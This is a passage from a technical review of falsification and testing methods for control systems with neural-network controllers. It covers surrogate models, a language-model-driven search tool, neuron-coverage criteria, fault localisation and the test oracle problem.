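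The comparison also used only one rival algorithm, simulated annealing. In the 2022 benchmark by Song and colleagues, simulated annealing missed violations that Breach found every time. PSY-TaLiRo's three zeros may therefore reflect a weakness of simulated annealing that another algorithm would not share. Shi and colleagues excluded Breach and several other tools because those tools work with Matlab or other languages, while the eight systems are written in Python.

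Shi and colleagues repeated the test on three of the systems with larger networks of 2,900 neurons, and PSY-TaLiRo's success rate dropped on only one. It fell from 99.8 to 17.6 per cent on the pole and cart, stayed at zero on the pendulum, and rose from 96.2 to 100 per cent on the self-driving car. Synthify again succeeded every time. But all these controllers take only a handful of numbers as input. For a controller that steers from camera images, Synthify would need a program with thousands of weights, which Shi and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

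### A linear model of the whole system

After Synthify replaced the controller with a program, the plant accounted for 66 per cent of its running time. FReaK replaces the plant as well, by fitting one linear model to the whole closed loop of controller and plant.

In a linear model, each quantity at the next moment is a weighted sum of the present quantities and inputs. Few real systems behave this way, but *Koopman linearisation* can make many of them nearly linear by adding extra quantities. Suppose a system has two variables that change as follows:

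next x = 0.9x

next y = 0.5y + x²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Adding a third variable, z = x², removes the square. The next value of z is (0.9x)², which is 0.81z, and the next value of y is 0.5y + z. All three equations are linear, and they describe the same system exactly.

For most systems, no short list of extra quantities gives an exact result, so the method finds the approximation that best fits simulated data. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) reports errors below a few per cent on test systems, using about 70 extra quantities for some of them. It leaves guaranteed limits on the error to future research.

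Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, describe how FReaK uses such a model:

1. Simulate the real system once with a random input.
2. Fit a Koopman model to the data.
3. Calculate the set of states that the model can reach with any permitted input.
4. Find the run within this set that has the lowest robustness score.
5. Simulate the real system with the input from that run.
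6. If the run violates the specification, stop. Otherwise, add the new data and return to step 2.

For step 4, FReaK writes the model and the specification as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole numbers, usually 0 or 1, represent choices, such as which part of an "or" holds or when an "eventually" comes true. A solver can then find the lowest score in the model, whereas simulated annealing or CMA-ES might stop at a local minimum. The result depends on the model's accuracy, but step 5 tests it on the real system even when the model predicts no violation.

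In the worst case, the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the method's bottleneck. Counting only simulations of the real system therefore leaves out much of FReaK's computation time.

#### The 2025 competition

One part of the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition let each team choose how to describe the input signals, and the other prescribed a format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank the tools on 21 requirements from the free-choice part, first by success rate and then by average number of simulations. Among the competition's entries, FReaK comes first on 20 of the 21. It found a violation of the transmission's speed limit after 4.8 simulations on average, while random sampling found none in 15,000.

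Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. Not every team attempted every benchmark, and some tools needed separate tuning for each one. FReaK also did less well in the prescribed format. On one requirement, that five cars in a line always stay more than 7.5 units apart, it found a violation in 7 of 10 runs, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FlexiFal, ForeSee and PSY-TaLiRo each found one in all ten.

A linear surrogate does not guarantee good results. ARIsTEO also fits a simple linear model, starting from a single simulation, and corrects it after each false alarm. It is meant for systems in which one simulation can take hours. It found no violation of the transmission's speed limit in ten runs. Part of the difference may be that ARIsTEO searches its model with S-TaLiRo's ordinary sampling rather than a solver, but the two tools also fit different models.

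### Neural networks and decision trees as surrogates

Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested two other surrogates in their tool FlexiFal. The one that needs more computation is a neural network that predicts the whole system's state from its starting state, the input signal and the time. Training it took between 6 minutes and more than 4 hours per system, on up to 34 million data points.

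This effort lets the tool use methods designed for attacking neural networks. *Adversarial attacks* look for small changes to an input that alter a network's output, such as changing a few pixels so that an image classifier labels a cat as a dog. FlexiFal uses them to find inputs that push the predicted state into an unsafe region, then checks the result on the real system. If the violation does not occur there, the tool excludes that input and tries again.

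The faster surrogate is a *decision tree*, which predicts the robustness score directly by applying a series of tests to the input. For the transmission, it might check whether the first throttle value is above 60 and then whether the first brake value is below 20. Each path ends in a group of similar inputs, labelled with the average score of the simulations in that group. FlexiFal picks a group with a negative average, or the one closest to zero if none is negative, and simulates random inputs from that group. If none of them violates the specification, it adds the results to its data and builds a new tree.

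The decision tree found violations for 33 of 37 requirements, compared with 14 for the neural network. Much of the gap arises because the network version handles only requirements of the form "never enter this region". Training the tree also took little time. On a model of an F-16 aircraft that must not hit the ground, it took 0.2 of the 537 seconds, and simulations for the training data took most of the rest.

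The tree's main drawback is that it needs a batch of those simulations before it can make its first prediction, so random sampling needs fewer simulations on easy requirements. For one requirement about the five cars, FlexiFal used 170 simulations on average and random sampling used 16. Kundu and colleagues also chose the batch size for each requirement by trial and error, and the published figures don't include the simulations they ran to choose it.

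The decision tree failed on the transmission's speed limit because a tree learns only from the behaviour in its data, and random inputs hardly ever hold full throttle for long. But once FlexiFal has found a dangerous group of inputs, it needs few extra simulations to find more violations. For the F-16, it found one violation with 400 simulations and 50 with 500.

None of the 37 requirements concerns a learned controller connected to a separate plant, so these results show only that the surrogates can work on other systems.

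*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) criticises earlier surrogates of whole systems for either leaving out part of the nonlinear behaviour or providing no usable gradients. A gradient shows how to change each input value to lower the score fastest, so a search that has one doesn't need to find this out by trial and error.

#### A surrogate that need not be accurate

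Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, use a surrogate that need not describe the system accurately. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce inputs together with the runs that might follow. DiffTilt then draws candidates with a probability proportional to

p × e^(βS)

where p is the candidate's probability under the diffusion model, S is an estimate of how close it comes to failure, and β sets how strongly the estimate counts. If β is 1, a candidate whose estimate is higher by 3 becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the others. The tool learns S from simulations of the real system.

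Their proof that this raises the chance of finding a failure assumes that S generally ranks failing candidates above safe ones. The method can therefore tolerate an inaccurate diffusion model but not an inaccurate S. They report results on the competition benchmarks that match or improve on those of existing tools.

### A language model as the search algorithm

Surrogates learn about a system from simulations, but engineers already know some things about it, such as that more throttle makes a car go faster. An ordinary search algorithm has to discover this by experiment, because it receives only ten numbers and a score.

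Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tried to supply this knowledge with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink files and puts them in a prompt with the STL formula. The language model outputs one list of numbers, and the tool simulates the system with that input. If there is no violation, the tool adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The prompt keeps the last ten attempts.

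For each attempt, the language model receives the robustness score, some values of the output signals, and the *critical moment*, which is the time that determines the score. For an "always" requirement, this is when the margin is smallest. In the transmission example, the prompt would include the score of 0.419 and the speed that produced it, 119.6 at 20 seconds. The language model therefore has some of the information that a single score leaves out.

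The main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and allowed 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation in the first simulation of every run. A purely numerical search can do that only by luck, because it has no information before its first simulation.

#### How much did the extra information help?

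Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, one more kind of information at a time to measure the effect of each. With only numbered inputs and scores, the model found a violation of the transmission's speed limit in 9 of 10 runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. With the signal names and the formula, it found one in every run, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

The output values helped more with other requirements. One requires the car's speed to stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds. To violate it, the car has to gain speed quickly while the engine stays slow. Names and the formula reduced the average number of simulations only from 60.2 to 50.7, but the output values brought it down to 14.2 and the critical moment to 9.3.

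Extra information can also hurt. On one requirement for the five cars, gpt-5-nano succeeded in all ten runs without names, but in only five with names and seven with the full prompt.

Signal names may also help because the benchmark was in the language model's training data. The transmission model has been public for about a decade, and published papers describe inputs that break its requirements. Repeating the tests with invented or misleading signal names would help distinguish recall of the benchmark from reasoning about the signals.

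#### When is it worth the cost?

A search that uses few simulations can still take a long time. On the transmission, each attempt with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds, and one requirement needed 3.3 attempts on average, or about four and a half minutes. Random sampling needed 74 simulations, so it would finish sooner if each took one second. The language model would save time only if a simulation took longer than about four seconds. It would do so for the systems that ARIsTEO targets, where a simulation can take hours.

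### Physical intuition and learned control

LLM-Falsifier ranked first on only one of the four requirements for neural network controllers, compared with 13 of the other 17. Three of these four requirements are for the levitating magnet, and the fourth is for the steam condenser, whose controller is a recurrent network. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

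| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | ForeSee | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, strict tolerance | 1 (97) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (115) | 10 (39) |
| Magnet, loose tolerance | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (238) | not run |
| Magnet, rise and settle | 10 (1.0) | 10 (192) | 0 | not run |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 | not run |

Khandait and colleagues did not run random sampling on the last three requirements in this input format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zeros for those tests, but the zeros probably stand for missing results, so they are not evidence that random inputs rarely violate these requirements.

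The language model's smaller budget doesn't explain its poor result under the strict tolerance. Random sampling needed 39 simulations on average, which gives it about a 93 per cent chance of finding a violation within 100. The language model succeeded in only one of ten runs, so its proposals were worse than random ones. The budget could matter more under the loose tolerance, where ForeSee needed 238 simulations on average.

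A likely reason is that the signals' names give little information about how these systems fail. Throttle affects speed in an obvious way, but the magnet's input is a target position, and the controller is supposed to make the magnet follow any permitted target. The network's weights determine which sequences of targets it follows poorly, and those weights can't be inferred from general knowledge of magnets. The steam condenser's input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and knowing that the system involves steam doesn't help predict which tiny fluctuation will push the pressure out of its band 30 seconds later.

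The apparent exception, the "rise and settle" result, probably doesn't come from physical understanding. To meet this requirement, the magnet must first rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2. All three language models in the study violated it with the first simulation in every run. The smallest did so even when the prompt contained no signal names or formula. The models probably proposed a simple input, such as a constant target, that happens to violate the requirement, much as Ernst and colleagues' sampler does.

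These results don't show that language models are bad at testing learned controllers in particular. A PID controller also works to cancel the obvious effects of its inputs, so the same model might do badly if one controlled the same magnet. LLM-Falsifier also failed in every run on two requirements about gears in the transmission, where the score has large flat regions even though there is no neural network. gpt-5-mini is a small model, and it generally did better than the two weaker models in the study, so a stronger one might find violations it missed.

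FReaK found violations of all four requirements in every run using a linear model with at most 20 extra quantities. A network can contain many nonlinear calculations and still produce a closed loop that behaves simply, especially when the inputs vary as little as they do in the condenser. Synthify's one-line steering program suggests the same. Both results count against the idea that searches fail on learned controllers simply because networks are complicated, although such simple models would miss violations that depend on finer details of a network.

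## Why is a network's behaviour over time hard to interpret, and does watching it help?

A learned controller can violate a requirement even when no single decision looks wrong. Suppose a cruise control network brakes 0.1 metres per second squared too gently throughout a ten-second slowdown. A tester who looked at any one command would probably not notice the error. By the end, the car is going 1 metre per second too fast and is 5 metres closer to the lead car than it should be.

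Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list such sequences of individually plausible decisions among the frequent causes of failure in systems with learned components. The robustness score measures how a run turned out, not what the network did along the way. Several research groups have therefore used the network's internals, or a model of the system's behaviour over time, to guide the search or trace failures. Their tools did better than standard ones in the groups' own tests, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the extra information and how much from trying more varied inputs.

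### Memory in the loop and in the network

A *feed-forward* network computes each command from its present inputs alone, so the same inputs always produce the same command. But its earlier commands helped bring the plant to its present state. With a command every 0.1 seconds, a 50-second run contains 500 commands, and each one affects the measurements used to compute all the later ones.

A *recurrent* network, such as the steam condenser controller in the ARCH-COMP competition, also carries numbers forward from one step to the next, called its *hidden state*. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that follows this rule, and the command equals the new value:

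new hidden state = 0.5 × old hidden state + measurement

Starting from zero, the measurements 0, 0, 1 lead to a final command of 1, while 1, 1, 1 lead to a final command of 1.75. The latest measurement is 1 in both cases, so a tester who sees only that measurement and the command can't explain the difference.

Traditional controllers can have memory too. The integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors, but it is one number with a known meaning, so an engineer can plot it and see when it grows too large. The hidden state of a recurrent network may consist of dozens of numbers that nobody has labelled.

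*Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why methods for debugging image classifiers don't carry over to controllers. A tester can give a classifier one picture and compare its answer with the correct label. With a controller, faults appear only in the closed loop, a failure usually results from a series of commands, and there is no list of correct commands to check against.

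### Do learned controllers lack visible limits?

An engineer can make part of a controller's behaviour easy to trace by adding a block that enforces a limit, such as a saturation block, which caps a signal at a fixed value. A tester can read the cap in the diagram and record when the signal reaches it.

In their study of 62 Simulink models, Yusuf and Gaaloul found blocks of this general kind in 10 of the 31 traditional controllers and 4 of the 31 AI-enabled ones. The breakdown by type gives a less simple picture:

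| Controller type | Models | Models with limit-enforcing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | 4 | 1 |
| State-based | 3 | 1 |
| Model predictive control | 6 | 0 |
| Conditional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other deep neural networks | 3 | 2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 5 | 2 |

All 23 reinforcement learning controllers use the same standard Simulink structure around the network, so they are closer to one design than to 23 independent ones. Four of the other eight AI-enabled controllers have limit-enforcing blocks, a higher share than among the traditional controllers. The study therefore shows that a widely used structure for reinforcement learning lacks these blocks, but it is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

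The six model predictive controllers have no such blocks either, but they normally include limits as constraints that an engineer can look up. A tester can't tell from the weights of a reinforcement learning network whether it learned a limit for all situations or only for those that came up in training.

Reviewers may not notice that limit-enforcing blocks are missing. Yusuf and Gaaloul asked 13 practitioners to rate, from 1 to 5, how essential different groups of blocks were in 12 of the models. The practitioners gave limit-enforcing blocks an average of 3.1 in AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 in traditional ones, although these blocks were rarer in the AI-enabled controllers. The researchers suspect that the practitioners mistook blocks that only reshape a signal for blocks that limit it. Only 5 of the 13 recognised the steam condenser model as AI-enabled, because its network sits among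 classical control blocks.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, since a test can't reveal an error in a line it never reaches. *Neuron coverage* applies the same idea to neural networks. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. If a set of tests covers 30 of a network's 40 neurons, coverage is 75 per cent.

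*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage for neural networks, the earliest from 2017. A typical tool starts with a few inputs, alters them, and uses coverage to choose which ones to alter next. These methods are based on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear.

The comparison with program code is loose. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but every neuron in an ordinary network computes an output every time the network runs, so the tester has to decide what counts as active. Errors also tend to depend on combinations of neurons, so a set of tests can activate every neuron without producing the combination that makes a car brake too late.

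Plain neuron coverage also ignores time. Take a neuron whose outputs at six successive steps are

0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1

With a threshold of 0.5, the run covers this neuron at the second step, and later steps don't change that. The same six values in rising order would give the same coverage, even though the neuron would grow steadily more active instead of switching on and off. In a controller, the switching might correspond to repeated short bursts of braking, and the steady rise to braking that builds gradually.

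Small networks add another problem. The controllers that Lyu and colleagues studied have between 15 and 90 neurons in their hidden layers, so under the plain measure, at most 90 inputs could raise the coverage of such a network. A few varied runs might cover all the neurons, and coverage could then no longer guide the search.

### Criteria that take time into account

*FalsifAI*, by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, defines eight coverage criteria for controllers, grouped by whether they concern activation at a moment, activation over an interval, or change in activation. Six can be checked on a single neuron. The table applies these six to the neuron above and to the same outputs in rising order (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9). The threshold is 0.5, an interval is three consecutive steps, and a jump is a change of at least 0.65 between neighbouring steps.

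| Criterion | Original order | Rising order |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold at some moment | Yes | Yes |
| Above the threshold for a whole interval | No | Yes |
| Upward jump | Yes (0.2 to 0.9) | No |
| Downward jump | Yes (0.9 to 0.1) | No |
| Rising throughout an interval | Yes (0.1, 0.7, 0.8) | Yes |
| Falling throughout an interval | No | No |

Under the other two criteria, a neuron is active if its output is among the k largest in its layer, either at some moment or for a whole interval. This avoids a fixed threshold, but the tester has to choose k.

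Coverage under each criterion is the share of neurons that have met it in at least one run. Lyu and colleagues, who adapted the same eight criteria for debugging, suggest that a neuron that stays active may correspond to a constant control action, and a rapid change to a brief action. These links are guesses and may not hold for every network. The tester also has to choose an interval that suits the plant. Lyu and colleagues used intervals of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds because the systems they studied change their behaviour within about a second.

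### FalsifAI: coverage chooses the starting points

FalsifAI combines these criteria with the ordinary robustness score in two loops. The first explores the network's behaviour, and the second looks for a violation:

1. Generate input signals, simulate the closed loop with each, and record the output of every neuron throughout the run.
2. Check whether a run activates any neuron that no earlier run has activated under the chosen criterion.
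3. Give priority to the inputs that raised the coverage.
4. Take one of these inputs as a starting point and change it step by step to lower the robustness score, as in ordinary falsification.
5. If the score becomes negative, report the input. Otherwise, continue with another starting point.

A search that restarts at random may use much of its budget on inputs that make the network do nearly the same thing. Coverage steers the search towards starting points where the network does something new. Coverage can also distinguish between inputs where the score is flat and gives no guidance. The journal article, *FalsifAI* (2023), presents this as a remedy for guidance that depends only on the system's output.

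In an earlier, smaller study, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried four coverage criteria on adaptive cruise control in 2021. Searches that took coverage into account found violations more often than those that did not.

The full evaluation used three systems (cruise control, engine fuel control and a power converter), six specifications and 18 networks, with more than 12,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues compared FalsifAI with a baseline labelled "Br&St", presumably for Breach and S-TaLiRo, and with a version of FalsifAI that chose its starting points by how well they covered the input space. The second comparison is more informative because both versions have the same two loops, so it shows what the information from inside the network adds.

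FalsifAI significantly outperformed the baseline, but did not always beat the version guided only by input coverage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, overall, the eight neuron criteria guide the search better than input coverage. But part of FalsifAI's advantage over the established tools probably comes from its more varied starting points, which a tester can get without examining the network's neurons.

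The success of Ernst and colleagues' randomised sampler on traditional systems supports the same conclusion. Comparing FalsifAI with that sampler would show whether using the network's activity helps beyond choosing inputs well, but the published evaluation doesn't include this comparison.

How a network was trained matters too. The *FalsifAI* code repository contains recorded training data for all three systems alongside models of the original controllers, which suggests that the networks learned by imitating those controllers. The controllers in the 2022 benchmark, where established tools missed violations so unevenly, were trained by reinforcement learning, so they may behave less like the traditional controllers they replace.

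### Following gradients through the network

Testers can also use the weights directly. Every operation in an ordinary network has a known slope, which measures how much its output changes for a small change in its input. Multiplying the slopes along the path from the input signal to the score gives the score's gradient.

Suppose the controller outputs u = −0.5x and an outside disturbance w also acts on the plant, so that the next state is x + u + w, or 0.5x + w. If x starts at 1, its value after three steps is

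x₃ = 0.125 + 0.25w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃

The requirement is that x₃ stays below 2, so the score is 2 − x₃. With every disturbance at 0.5, x₃ and the score are both 1. The gradient of the score is (−0.25, −0.5, −1), so raising any disturbance lowers the score, and the last one has the greatest effect. Raising all three to 1.1 brings x₃ to 2.05, which violates the requirement.

A black-box search would need one extra simulation per number to estimate these slopes, which means three here and ten for an input signal described by ten numbers. A gradient calculation gets all the slopes from one run.

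Yaghoubi and Fainekos developed this approach for learned controllers in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018). The testing is grey-box because the tester needs the network's weights but only limited information about the plant, namely how it responds to small changes near a given run. In their experiments, the gradient search combined with random sampling outperformed simulated annealing. However, simulated annealing is a modest baseline, given the violations it missed in the 2022 benchmark.

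Long runs make gradients harder to use. In the example, each step halves the effect of an earlier disturbance, so about a millionth of it remains after 20 steps. This near-zero gradient is accurate, because the controller cancels disturbances, but it gives almost no information about the early part of the signal. In an unstable system, small changes grow instead. If each step multiplies a change by 1.2, the change is about 9,000 times as large after 50 steps, and the gradient is accurate only for tiny adjustments to the input. With a recurrent network, the calculation also has to follow each change through the hidden state.

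A gradient describes only the neighbourhood of one run, so a search that follows it can still get stuck in a local minimum. Random sampling gives the search new starting points, much as coverage does in FalsifAI.

*2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019), the falsification competition's report, noted that researchers had begun to use knowledge of a system's internals. But knowledge of the weights has not proved necessary on the competition's benchmarks for learned controllers, since FReaK succeeded on them with only a linear surrogate.

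### A finite map of the system's behaviour

Researchers can also study behaviour over time without looking at individual neurons. Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Mosaic*, build a simplified model of the whole closed loop from recorded runs. They group similar states and estimate how likely the system is to move from one group to another. The result is a *Markov decision process*, a finite model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action.

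A toy version for cruise control might have three groups of states: "far", "close" and "too close". Suppose the recorded runs give these probabilities for a lead car that keeps slowing down gently:

| From | To far | To close | To too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Close | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The chance of a violation within two steps is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 12 per cent, from "close" and 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, from "far". A search can therefore concentrate on inputs that bring the car into the "close" group, and a monitor can warn when the real car enters it. Xie and colleagues use their model for both purposes and report that the guided search outperformed existing falsification tools.

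This kind of model is much easier to read than a table of neuron outputs, because an engineer can see which situations tend to come before a failure. But the model depends on how the tester groups the states. If "close" includes both a car that is catching up quickly and one that is falling back, the 10 per cent chance of a violation is an average that fits neither. With a recurrent controller, two runs can have the same gap and speeds but different hidden states, and then continue differently. The tester would have to group by hidden state too, which can create far more groups.

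The probabilities also come from recorded runs. If those runs never include a dangerous transition, its estimated probability is zero, and the model does not guide the search towards it.

### Tracing a failure back to neurons

Once a tester has found some violations, records of the network's activity can help locate their cause. Tactical, a tool by Lyu and colleagues, adapts a method that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. The method assumes that a faulty line runs more often in failing tests than in passing ones.

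For each neuron, Tactical counts the failing and passing tests in which the neuron was active under one of the eight criteria. In a failing test, it considers only the time before the violation began, since later activity can't have caused it. It then calculates how suspicious each neuron is. One of the formulas is

suspicion = F / (F + P)

where F is the share of failing tests in which the neuron was active and P is the share of passing tests. Suppose 20 of 100 tests fail, and a neuron was active in 18 of the failing tests and 20 of the 80 passing ones. F is then 0.9 and P is 0.25, so the suspicion is 0.78. A neuron that was active in every test would get 0.5.

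Lyu and colleagues tested this on cruise control, fuel control, a water tank and the steam condenser, with two networks for each. They planted faults by giving one or more weights a new value within the range of the network's other weights. They kept a faulty network only if it failed between 10 and 90 per cent of its 100 tests, which left 3,504 faulty networks. They used a fifth of these to choose the settings and the rest for the main comparison.

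The table shows the share of faulty neurons that each criterion found. Each figure is averaged over lists that contain up to a fifth of the network's neurons, and over the 12 combinations of network and requirement.

| Criterion | Average result |
|---|---|
| Rise by more than a threshold | 0.21 |
| Above a threshold at some moment | 0.20 |
| Rising throughout an interval | 0.19 |
| Above a threshold for an interval | 0.19 |
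| Among the k largest at some moment | 0.18 |
| Fall by more than a threshold | 0.18 |
| Among the k largest for an interval | 0.17 |
| Falling throughout an interval | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 0.10 |

Every criterion did considerably better than random choice, so neuron activity does contain information about failures. But the criteria that take time into account added little. The simplest criterion, activation at a single moment, came a close second and did better than activation over an interval.

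Lyu and colleagues also found that the lowest of three thresholds worked best. At that setting, a neuron counts as active if its output ever exceeds the lowest value recorded in the network. This test is very easy to pass, so it can fail to distinguish one neuron from another. On one of the condenser networks, three of the criteria had the same result, slightly below that of random choice.

The suspicious neurons can also guide repairs. Lyu and colleagues used a search algorithm to adjust the weights of the neurons that Tactical had picked out in 12 networks with planted faults and six whose training had gone badly. The networks passed between 12 and 89 per cent of their tests before the repair and every test afterwards. But the algorithm searched for weights that passed a given set of tests, so this doesn't show that the repaired controllers are safe on other inputs. It's also unclear how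 much Tactical contributed, because Lyu and colleagues didn't try repairing randomly chosen neurons.

An earlier tool from the same group, Spectacle, looks for faulty weights instead of whole neurons. It also examines the series of commands that led up to a violation. According to *Benchmarks*, a page on the project's website, the group tested Spectacle on the same four systems.

Neither tool is designed to find a first violation, because both need failing tests to start from. In Tactical's experiments, the planted faults caused at least one test in ten to fail. A network with a single rare violation would give the tools very little to compare.

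### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

The main objection to coverage is that raising it may not help find faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered test inputs to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to favour certain outputs. Most of this work concerned image classifiers, so it doesn't directly show whether the same is true of controllers.

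The replication of a tool called MDPFuzz is more relevant to control, because MDPFuzz tests systems that make a series of decisions, including ones trained by reinforcement learning. It measures coverage by the states the system passes through, not by its neurons. The tool estimates how likely a new sequence of states is, given those already observed, and favours inputs that lead to unlikely sequences. Its developers reported that this guidance helped it find more failures.

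In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues reimplemented the tool from its published description and tested it on the four original systems and three new ones. They also ran a version without the coverage guidance. In most cases this version found more faults, even after they had tried different settings. They concluded that this coverage model does not help find more faults.

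One possible reason is that unusual behaviour is often harmless. An ego car that follows a lead car at an odd speed produces a new sequence of states, and so does one that is about to crash. Rewarding novelty does not steer the search towards the crash. Measuring coverage also takes computing time that could be used for more simulations.

Recent reviews are cautious about coverage but don't reject it. Guo and colleagues list how a network's structural coverage relates to the aims of testing as an open problem. Zheng and colleagues go further, writing that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily improve fault detection and provides little evidence about the safety of a whole system. Lei Ma, one of the researchers who developed FalsifAI, co-wrote the agenda.

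A defender of FalsifAI could reply that these criticisms concern a different use of coverage. FalsifAI uses coverage only to choose where each search starts, and the robustness score then directs the search towards a violation. It doesn't rely on coverage alone to find violations or treat high coverage as a sign that testing is complete. An unusual but harmless starting point wastes some simulations, but the search can move on from it. The results from Tactical also support the view that neuron activity is related to failures.

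The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Tactical's results show that faulty neurons behave differently in failing and passing tests, but not that activating new neurons leads a search to violations it would otherwise miss. The FalsifAI experiments address that question more directly, but the advantage over plain input coverage was inconsistent. Testers with access to a network's internals have some reason to try FalsifAI when other searches find nothing, but 100 per cent neuron coverage is not good evidence that a controller is safe.

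### Measuring coverage of situations

Zheng and colleagues propose measuring *behavioural coverage* instead, which means recording which situations the tests have put the system in. They suggest doing this at three levels. For cruise control, a tester might ask:

- Have the tests included the relevant events and combinations of events, such as a lead car that brakes, speeds up and brakes again?
- Have they included the known ways of failing, such as closing in too fast after a long period of steady driving?
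- Have they come close to the boundaries of safe operation, such as a gap only just above the safe distance?

These questions are easier to connect with safety than the share of active neurons. An engineer can also see from a gap in the coverage which test to write next, but few would know how to activate neuron 23.

Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and report no experiments on it. The nearest evidence comes from traditional systems, where Ernst and Fejlek's search found more violations when it favoured runs with unusual outputs. But in the MDPFuzz replication, favouring unusual states generally didn't help. Behavioural coverage may therefore depend heavily on which situations the tester chooses to count, and it will not identify a situation as untested if nobody listed it.

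## How does a tester know that a behaviour is wrong?

A coverage measure can show which situations the tests have reached, but testers also need a way to judge whether the controller behaved correctly in them. In falsification, the STL formula determines this, so a better search can't make up for a missing or wrong formula.

In software engineering, the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a reliable standard of correct behaviour. The 2026 survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* traces it to expected outputs that are unknown, ambiguous or require too many resources to obtain, and lists machine learning models among the systems affected. Anyone can check whether a sorting program has put a list in order, but few controllers allow such a simple check.

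### Why learning makes the problem harder

Most control tasks have many correct solutions. Shiyu Zhang's doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, *Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (2026), gives the example of flying an aircraft from Hong Kong to New York, which a pilot can do in countless acceptable ways. Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell whether a behaviour is wrong, because the same training program can produce many different acceptable controllers.

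The thesis illustrates this with two controllers that balance an upright pendulum. One steadies it in 10 seconds on average but lets it swing up to 15 degrees too far. The other takes 15 seconds and never overshoots by more than 5 degrees. Without a requirement, neither is wrong. The first fails if the overshoot must stay below 10 degrees, and the second fails if the average settling time must be below 12 seconds.

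With a traditional controller, a tester can at least consult the design. Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* that control engineers start from simplifying assumptions, for example that a drone's motors never reach full power. Control theory guarantees how the system will behave as long as these assumptions hold. Mandrioli and colleagues call the situations in which the system behaves as designed its *design scope*. Unexpected behaviour inside the design scope points to a mistake in the software, while behaviour outside it needs testing because the theory no longer predicts it.

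A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such account of what each part is for. Training adjusts its weights to increase a reward, which is a poor substitute for a specification. In the fuel control system, Song and colleagues rewarded the network for keeping the air-to-fuel ratio close to its reference value and penalised it when the deviation passed a threshold. They also added a small penalty based on the network's previous command, to make its commands steadier. As with the cruise control reward, high rewards at some moments can offset low ones at others.

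Suppose the reward is 1 − 5μ for each second the deviation μ is at most 0.2, and −1 for each second it is higher. One controller holds μ at 0.01 for 29 seconds and lets it reach 0.25 for one second. It earns 29 × 0.95 − 1, or 26.55. Another holds μ at 0.15 for all 30 seconds and earns 30 × 0.25, or 7.5. Training would favour the first controller, but only the second satisfies the requirement that μ never exceeds 0.2.

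### What the formula leaves out

Falsification takes the oracle problem as solved. It can find violations of the formula, but not harmful behaviour that the formula doesn't mention.

Song and colleagues wrote five requirements for adaptive cruise control, covering the safe distance to the lead car, how long the gap stays comfortable, how quickly it recovers, the set speed, and whether the car moves at all. None of them limits how abruptly the ego car speeds up and brakes. A controller that switched between moderate braking and moderate acceleration several times a second could satisfy all five. Passengers would notice at once, but a falsification tool would find no violation, whatever algorithm it used and however long it searched. The searches in the 2022 benchmark used only the safe-distance requirement.

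Knowledge of the system doesn't remove this limit. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as a search algorithm, and it searched only for violations of the formula in its prompt.

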